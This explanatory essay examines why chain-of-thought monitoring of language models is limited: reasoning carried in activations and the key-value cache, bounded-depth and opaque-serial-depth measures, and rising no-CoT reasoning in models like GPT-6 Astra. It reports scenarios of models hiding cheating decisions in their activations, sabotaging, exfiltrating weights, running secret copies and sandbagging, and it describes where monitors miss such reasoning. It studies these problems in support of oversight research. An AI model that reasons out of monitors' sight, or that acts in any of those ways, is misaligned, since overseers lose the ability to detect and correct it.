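# Broadcast and local computation as a limit on chain-of-thought monitoring

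## Written reasoning as a shared channel inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer a question or take an action, and they read it back as they continue. This text is called the chain of thought, or CoT. It is mostly ordinary language, so a person or a second model can check it for signs of error or misbehaviour, which researchers call CoT monitoring. But the text holds only part of the computation. The rest takes place in numbers inside the network, and a monitor that reads only the text has no access to them.

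### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has one position in the sequence. At every position the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a memory shared by all the layers, where each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. The vector starts out encoding little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next one.

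A layer does two kinds of work. Its feed-forward part transforms the vector at one position without looking anywhere else. Its attention part fetches information from earlier positions. For every position s the layer computes a key k(s) and a value v(s), both of them vectors, and for the current position t it computes a query q(t). It then compares the query with every key up to that point and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

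output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · v(s), summed over all s ≤ t, with a(t,s) proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights a(t,s) add up to 1. Real models run many of these comparisons in parallel in each layer.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random using those probabilities. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. The new token is then added to the input, and the next pass begins.

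A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. By the time it adds, 340 and 68 are part of its input, just as if the user had typed them.

### Two routes from one step to the next

An earlier step can inform a later one through those written tokens or through attention. Keys and values at earlier positions do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each pass. Every later position can read from this cache, so a later step can use an earlier result that never appears in the text.

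A result that the model has not written down can only move upward through the layers. Suppose layer 30 of a forty-layer model computes the number 340 at position 100, and the model doesn't write it down. Layer 31 can use the result at position 100 and at every later position, because the keys and values it stored for position 100 come from a vector that already contains the result. Layers 1 to 30 cannot use it at any position, because their stored keys and values come from vectors that existed before layer 30 had finished. No later position attends to the top layer's output, so whatever that layer computes can affect later positions only through the choice of token.

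Writing the number down removes the restriction. The token 340 enters at the bottom of the network at the next position, and all forty layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, bases its case for monitoring on the fact that written text is the only path from higher layers back to lower ones in a standard transformer. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text somewhere. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak called this a serendipitous property of transformers. Other architectures may not have this property.

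### Broadcast, local computation and the global workspace

A model broadcasts a result when it makes the result available to many later computations. Both routes can broadcast by this definition, because a written token reaches every later pass and an entry in the cache can too. Local computation is unwritten computation whose intermediate results serve only a few later parts of the network. A likely example is the running count of characters in a line, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Language models keep this count because it helps predict where the line will end, but they don't need it for most other purposes.

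The contrast between broadcast and local computation comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. As Dehaene and Naccache summarise it, the brain contains many specialised processors for jobs such as vision, language and motor control, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. Conscious processing selects one piece of information and sends it to all of them, so that any of them can act on it. *Human Consciousness* compares this arrangement to a large audience in which many small groups each work on their own problem, and one problem can be put to the whole hall. The groups compete for that chance because there is only one hall. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Baars as writing that "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment".

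This theory does not require that outsiders be able to read what is broadcast. In a brain, the broadcast is a pattern of neural activity, and other people learn about it mainly because it also reaches the processors that produce speech. Similarly, all later positions in a transformer can access its cache, but the cache consists of numbers that a reader can't interpret without special tools. Gurnee and colleagues also found a small set of internal representations, the J-space, that many circuits in the network share and that need not appear in the output. So the written text is one shared channel among others, the one that people can usually read.

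The comparison with brains has limits. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors. They also note that the sharing they observed happens within a single forward pass, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back. Dehaene and Naccache think the token loop partly substitutes for this feedback, because a model that keeps writing also keeps taking its own output as input.

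### How much each route could carry

The two routes differ greatly in capacity. With a vocabulary of 262,144 (2^18) tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most 18 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, so a model would need 3,641 tokens to write out one such vector in full. The cache holds keys and values for every layer at every position.

These figures are upper limits on what tokens and vectors can carry. Most tokens carry far less than 18 bits because the context makes them predictable. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the draw conveys about 0.08 bits on average. Vectors also carry less than their limit. Much of a vector's content may repeat what neighbouring vectors hold, changing the last digit of one of its numbers will rarely affect anything downstream, and later layers can extract only what their weights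 respond to.

The calculation also doesn't show which kinds of information go into the text and which stay in the activations. A decision to cheat on a task takes only one bit, so it could easily fit in a single token or in a vector where no reader will find it. The calculation does show that the text cannot be a complete record of the activations.

### What a monitor reads, and what it can miss

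Korbak and colleagues define a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action, or look more closely. In current practice, the monitor is often a language model that reviews an agent's actions, chain of thought, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Monitoring is sometimes easy, as in the cases Korbak and colleagues collected in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

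Some monitors don't see the original reasoning text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access: the activations, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the final explanation that the user sees. A summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs to judge the model's confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

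Even with the raw text in hand, a monitor can miss something in three ways.

A model may never write down the step a monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could do a hard task while writing harmless-looking reasoning, with the incriminating part staying in its activations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that CoT monitoring will not catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

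The written reasoning may not have caused the model's answer. On an easy question, the activations can determine the answer before the model writes anything, and the reasoning that follows is then a justification after the fact. A monitor that reads this reasoning isn't checking the computation that produced the answer. Korbak argued in the talk that researchers overstate this problem because they so often test models on questions that don't require a chain of thought. That is a fair point about hard tasks, but the problem remains for easy ones, which include some harmful actions.

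Alternatively, the text did matter, but the reader cannot understand it. The model may have switched to another language, written gibberish, or given familiar words its own meanings.

### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be unfaithful. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a model added two numbers and then described a method that had little to do with its actual computation.

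Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4 and give 0 to text in a different language from the user's question. The model DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese regardless of the user's language. Such reasoning could be faithful but useless to a reader who knows only English.

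The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Emmons and colleagues imagine a model writing that it will lie to a user to get full control of the user's computer. Almost any monitor could flag that, even if the rest of the text were muddled. Monitorability always depends on who is reading and what they want to find out.

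Emmons and colleagues also measured coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model grade the chains of thought of five models, using only difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility was 97% to 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was 95% to 99%. These scores are high, but the test was narrow. No model was trying to hide anything, and a text can lead a reader to the right answer by steps the model did not take. The scores also date from October 2025, and by December 2026 Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on had begun to weaken, some faster than they had expected.

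A good result on one of these properties may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, a model analysed computer code for security flaws, and the researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. When they neutralised that direction, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the written step corresponds to something that affects the answer, though the result was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051). In the second, a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%, so it judged the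 reasoning poorly even though the text was available and readable. In one case, the model attributed a buffer overflow to null characters embedded in a string. The jury unanimously accepted this explanation, which was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

The other experiment showed the opposite pattern. The researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly distinguished the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer from those where it had not. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the researchers could not verify that the reasoning was faithful. The monitor may not have needed the reasoning, because a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

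## How much sequential computation fits between two written tokens

A transformer has to write down at least part of any long enough piece of reasoning, because a result can return to a lower layer only if it is written. How much this helps a monitor depends on how much reasoning the model can do in a single pass through its layers.

### The bounded-depth argument

If each step in a chain of reasoning needs the result of the previous step, and one layer can do one step, then a forty-layer model can do forty steps without writing any of them down. Writing filler before the answer, such as a thousand dots, lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't make the chain longer. Each dot's position has its own forty layers, but the result of step forty is already at the top of the network, and there is no forty-first layer to use it. To reach step forty-one, the model has to write down an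 intermediate result and start again from the bottom layer.

This holds for ordinary transformers. Some newer designs run the same layers repeatedly and let early rounds read what later rounds stored at previous positions. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) points out that in these designs the chain of unwritten computation can grow with the length of the text.

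Korbak and colleagues apply the argument to dangerous behaviour. They expect the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, to require a lot of planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results, and on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought for this. They add that models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, so by default people can understand the chain of thought. They call these two points together the externalized reasoning property.

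The same paper also claims that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, which comes from the architecture and which a model can't avoid. Training produced the propensity, and more training could remove it, for example by penalising long chains of thought. A model might also stop writing out its reasoning if it learned that someone was reading it. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the model could have done any bad reasoning in its activations.

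Most of the early successes of CoT monitoring don't show whether the model needed to write out its reasoning or was just in the habit of doing so. A model that writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test may have done so for either reason. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much each contributed. We therefore can't infer from those successes how well monitoring would work on a model that had lost the habit.

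### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The forty-step picture counts each layer as one step, but a layer performs many operations in parallel, so some problems that seem to need many steps can be solved in a few layers. Complexity theory, the study of what resources problems require, distinguishes these problems from others by describing a computation as a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also how long the computation would take if every gate had its own processor.

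Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a constant-depth circuit of threshold gates can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. Longer inputs require more gates but no more depth. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number with about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is a reasonable description of real models.

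Complexity theorists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰. If some widely believed conjectures are true, many ordinary problems, including solving a system of linear equations, lie outside TC⁰, so a transformer that answers at once cannot solve them exactly for all input lengths. The proof doesn't apply to chain of thought, because there the model reads back its own output.

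Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all the positions in a training text at the same time, which makes training at massive scale practical but also makes its computation shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to do much longer chains of unwritten reasoning will have to give up some training efficiency.

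*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can compute. In the construction, each written token is the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the attention part of the network looks up the gate's two inputs in the text, the feed-forward part combines them, and the model writes the result. The circuit can be much deeper than the transformer because the model reads each written value back in at its first layer.

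The steps have to carry intermediate results. Li, Liu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly, as they would expect from their theory. They also proved that a chain of thought with only about log n tokens adds little, because there are few enough possible chains for a shallow circuit to try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

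They then trained small transformers from scratch on several problems, with and without a chain of thought. One was adding a list of numbers modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network can count the ones, the twos and so on at the same time, then combine the counts. Shallow models could solve this at moderate lengths without a chain of thought if the researchers gave them the running totals as extra labels during training.

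In another problem, the models had to combine a list of shuffles of five objects and work out where one object ends up. The order of the shuffles matters, and counting doesn't help. Accuracy mostly stayed around 20% without a chain of thought, which is what a model would get by guessing one of the five positions. The models did well with a chain of thought.

A computer can combine the shuffles in parallel, joining the first with the second while it joins the third with the fourth, and then combining the results in pairs. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds this way, compared with 999 steps in order. Li, Liu and colleagues call the shuffles inherently serial, which is true only in the sense that no constant depth is enough for lists of every length, if the conjectures hold. A depth that grows very slowly with the length of the list is enough.

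In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large a problem a transformer of a given depth can solve. The shuffles belong to a family of problems called regular languages, which can be solved by reading a string one symbol at a time and tracking which of a fixed number of states applies. They found that 32 layers are enough for any such problem on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000 symbols. For deciding whether two points in a network are connected, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. So every four extra layers double the length of string a model can handle, and every two extra layers double the size of the network. The calculation shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But in their experiments on hard regular languages, the depth needed to learn the task also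 grew with the logarithm of the length.

This weakens the bounded-depth argument quite a bit. A model with 80 layers may have a shortcut that needs no writing, even for a task that a person can do only one step at a time. Some problems do seem to lack such shortcuts. One is evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, which Li, Liu and colleagues also tested. Another is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites an old result that low-depth circuits can't solve this planning problem in general, again under widely believed conjectures. That is good news for monitoring, since planning is the most important thing for a monitor to detect. But the result is about the hardest cases, and the planning that a misbehaving model has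 to do may be easy.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but comparing actual models requires a number for each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure sequential computation in elementary operations rather than layers, because designers disagree about what a layer is, and an attention layer does more consecutive work than a simple linear one. An elementary operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or applies a function to a single number. Anything that involves more numbers is built from these operations. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because each round can add the numbers in pairs.

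The depth of a network that computes a function f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (length of the longest path in C)

where the minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this condition, a gigantic table listing the right output for every input would give almost any function a low depth.

The next step is to choose which points in the computation count as interpretable. The prompt and the final output always do, and for an ordinary language model Brown-Cohen and colleagues include every written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between interpretable points that doesn't pass through another one. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context the model can handle, regardless of how many tokens it writes in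 total.

They illustrate the count on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 2 operations in a row.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds up the four products in pairs (2) and applies a ReLU (1), which makes 4.
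- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, even though the network does many more than nine operations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same count by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
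| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the first token's vector and producing the final scores add 48. The total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

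Across the family, the depth is between 173 and 188 per layer, so it is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Context length has little effect, as doubling the context of the smallest model adds only 8 to its depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the count automatically. It takes seconds, where a careful count by hand can take hours, but it misses some simplifications and its results are about 28% too high. They used it to compare an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 11 billion parameters at a time, and 11,268 for the ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth.

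The comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B had 48 layers and its maximum of about 128,000 tokens. The number of layers matters much more than the length of the text. In the hand-derived formula for Gemma 3 12B, reducing the text to 512 tokens lowers the depth by only 128. The two models also differ in depth per layer (146 against 235), but that difference can't be attributed to the experts because the models differ in width and other details too.

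A later count with the same program gave the opposite result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the next generation, Gemma 4, at a context of 256,000 tokens. The upper bound on depth was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion. A mixture-of-experts architecture alone is therefore not a good reason to expect lower depth.

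### The Redwood Research version

The count depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that judgement with a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wants AI companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. For that purpose, companies have to be able to apply the rule before training starts, using only the architecture and the training plan.

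Under this rule, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand. Code and images count as well as text.
- The model can't output anything there beyond the tokens it learned in that way. A design that adds new tokens without human meanings, or passes on a vector alongside the token, fails.
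- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data, for instance as a code for its own activations.

Sheffield and colleagues clarify that training must not send gradients back through the token. Gradients are the signals used to adjust each part of a network so that later parts do better. If they passed through the token, training could turn it into whatever was most useful to the next pass, regardless of its meaning in human language.

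They also use more powerful gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so it can often do a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU in one go. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, this leads to the estimate

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms come from long sums. In each layer, there are three sums over the width of the network and one over the inner width of the feed-forward part, which is typically four times as large. That gives 4 log₂ d + 2. Matching a query with a key takes a sum over typically 128 numbers, which adds 7, and collecting the values takes a sum over the text, which adds log₂ S. Other operations add about 8, and 2 + 7 + 8 makes the 17 in the formula.

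Suppose a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the width would add 240 to this total, doubling the length of the text would add 60, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

Depths from the two methods are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a depth of 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half as much, because each gate in their method does more. They therefore suggest that a company with a secret architecture should report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

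By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has also grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Under common scaling rules, that parameter count grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. As long as companies keep using standard transformers, the limit on unwritten reasoning should rise only gradually.

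Outsiders know less about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation in the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, released in 2023. Sheffield and colleagues point out that open models barely got deeper after GPT-4. If OpenAI's own models followed the same pattern or even got somewhat shallower, Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

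### What a low depth guarantees

Low depth means that long chains of reasoning have to go through tokens, but people may still be unable to read those tokens. In the Redwood version, reasoning that has turned into gibberish during training still counts as readable if the model started from human language and nobody changed what kind of data the tokens are. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition because nobody can know before training whether a chain of thought will stay legible, and because requiring legibility would give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. Their choice makes sense for a number that companies are supposed to report, but a model could score well on it even when the text is useless to a monitor.

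Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and asking what training rewarded the text for. Learning to imitate human writing favours ordinary meanings, whereas reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards whatever helps the model reach the right answer. They think imitation still has much more influence on current models, but that this could change if companies scale up reinforcement learning. The choice of what to call interpretable can affect the calculation more than anything else. Engels and colleagues get either 23,571 or 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, a model that refines many tokens at once, depending on whether they count its intermediate states as interpretable.

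Even if the text is perfectly readable, a model's depth limits only serial work. In a single forward pass over a long text, a model does a vast amount of computation in parallel. It could weigh many possible actions at once, or recall a plan it memorised in training. Sheffield and colleagues accept this, but argue that dangerous projects, such as secretly running copies of a model inside the company that built it, would eventually require a model to settle on one strategy and keep improving it, which is serial work. That seems plausible for a long project but less so for a harmful choice that takes only a few steps, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning.

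It is also hard to translate a depth of 5,160 into an amount of thinking. Most of those operations are additions inside long sums. Each layer in the example above accounts for 86 of the 5,160 operations and gives the model one more chance to look something up in the earlier text based on what it has just found. The number of layers, 60, is therefore probably a better guide than 5,160 to the number of consecutive lookups.

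Some operations add depth but no reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers, and it runs this procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run has a depth of 100, for a total of 12,200, although the procedure has no learned parameters and could hardly hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

All these figures are upper bounds. A cleverer circuit might compute the same function with less depth, and a trained model may use only a small part of the depth it has. An upper bound is the useful kind for safety, because it rules out any unwritten reasoning that needs more depth. But the bound stays the same when a model gets better at using its depth. Researchers have trained models to do in one forward pass several steps that the models used to write out. Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves the depth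 unchanged although less of the reasoning appears in the text, so they regard depth as a complement to direct measurements of what models can do without a chain of thought.

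## What models can solve without writing anything

To see how much of its depth a model actually uses, researchers stop it from writing and check which problems it can still solve.

### How researchers measure it

Testers either switch off the model's reasoning mode or tell the model to answer at once. The strictest tests require a one-token answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so the model has to finish the whole computation in one pass through its layers. Tests that allow a longer answer, such as a computer program, are less strict because the first lines of the program become input for the rest and can hold intermediate results.

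Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into human time. They estimate how long a skilled person would need for each question, and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. The no-CoT time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success without writing any reasoning. With a horizon of 10 minutes and k = 1, a model would solve half of 10-minute tasks and a quarter of 30-minute tasks.

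A model may have seen a test question during training and remember the answer, which makes its unwritten reasoning look better than it is. Many commercial models can also write reasoning that the provider hides from the user, so a short answer doesn't prove that the model wrote nothing else. Testers can check for this in the reasoning token count the provider reports.

Other problems make a model look less capable than it is. A model that has learned to reason in writing may do badly when a tester forbids it, and might do better with a different prompt. It might also underperform on purpose. And when a model answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark can't measure the limit of its ability.

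The time a person takes to answer a question also doesn't correspond to any fixed number of consecutive steps inside a model. A person may spend ten minutes on a question because there is a lot to read, because a formula is hard to remember, or because the first two approaches fail. A network can read in parallel, recall the formula immediately and try all three approaches at the same time.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

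Gould and colleagues published the largest set of such measurements in *Think Fast* (June 2026), using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated a horizon of just over 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though this is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. They also found that horizons were doubling about once a year. If that rate held, a 3-minute horizon in mid-2026 would grow to 12 minutes by mid-2028 and 48 minutes by mid-2030.

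GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of this trend within months. In early September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Researchers then ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* suite. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

These high scores made the horizon hard to calculate. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the usual method gave 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite. The fitted curve was so flat that a small change in the data could move its halfway point by hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval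 from 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead left out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved, they got 9 minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

This result depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. With three of them instead of ten, the median estimate rises from 21 to 39 minutes, and with only one, to over an hour. Nobody has shown that Astra would fail all tasks of two hours or more, and its results on the longest real tasks don't suggest a sudden drop. We can be fairly confident that its horizon is above 8 minutes, but the upper end is mostly guesswork. Even so, a yearly doubling from 3 minutes would not have reached 15 minutes until late 2028, or 40 minutes until early 2030.

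The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. The results accompany its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the test. Without writing out any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty and don't mean that Astra did the equivalent of 40 minutes of a student's step-by-step thinking. On the competition mathematics questions in the *Think Fast* suite, Astra's horizon was 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41), which is reasonably close given that the questions and time estimates differ.

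Astra improved much more on some tasks than on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without a chain of thought:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Open-ended questions about strategic scheming | 36 | 85 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
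| Predicting the results of software tests | 54 | 98 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Abstract patterns and causal reasoning rose most, while grid puzzles barely moved. Astra's horizon was about 1.5 minutes on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen. In these puzzles, each number a solver fills in limits the next choice, and a wrong guess may not become apparent until many steps later. A network of limited depth should have the most difficulty with such long chains of dependent steps. Chess puzzles fit this explanation less well, since they also require looking ahead, yet Astra solved most of them, perhaps because it recognises many positions without searching.

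A single horizon hides how much Astra's results vary between benchmarks. Sixteen of the benchmarks each gave a usable horizon, ranging from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of about 4 minutes. That median understates Astra's ability because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved. But these results still show that the pooled horizon of 15 to 40 minutes doesn't predict how well Astra will do on a particular kind of task.

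### Why better pretraining leads to more unwritten reasoning

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) discusses recurrent depth, an unusual design that Astra reportedly uses and that may explain part of the jump. But no-CoT ability also rises because developers keep getting better at pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a network learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

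The standard measure of how well a base model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(i) )

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

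In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), most of them at OpenAI, studied how decisions at each stage of development affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought (no-CoT ability) and its ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning text contains (CoT controllability). They found that models with lower base-model perplexity had better no-CoT ability, and that some architecture changes also improved it.

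One likely reason for the link is that a model cannot write notes during pretraining. Suppose a textbook gives an exercise and then the answer, with no working in between. To predict the answer, the model has to work it out inside the network, so training rewards unwritten reasoning. Many other texts also skip steps, such as a detective story that names the culprit or a programmer's comment that states what a function returns.

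Wang and colleagues call no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out reasoning that a monitor can read. They still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This matters particularly to OpenAI, which treats monitorability as central to its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to provide it.

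In December, draganover (2026) made the same point more sharply in a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post collects evidence that better perplexity consistently goes along with greater no-CoT ability, and argues that work on perplexity therefore makes models harder to monitor. It calls on all leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. It adds that architectural improvements can raise no-CoT ability further.

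A correlation between models doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the change. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more data, and they may have more layers. But developers face much the same problem either way, because they usually lower perplexity by adding parameters and data. They can avoid a recurrent design by accepting some loss of efficiency, but forgoing better pretraining is much harder because nearly everything else a model can do depends on it.

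Whether monitoring gets worse overall also depends on what people ask models to do. If no-CoT horizons double while the tasks developers give agents become four times as long, a larger share of the work may need text. A published relationship between perplexity and no-CoT ability would therefore be more useful alongside the same model's horizon with a chain of thought, because the gap between the two horizons would roughly indicate how much the model still gains from writing.

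### Extra tokens that contain no reasoning

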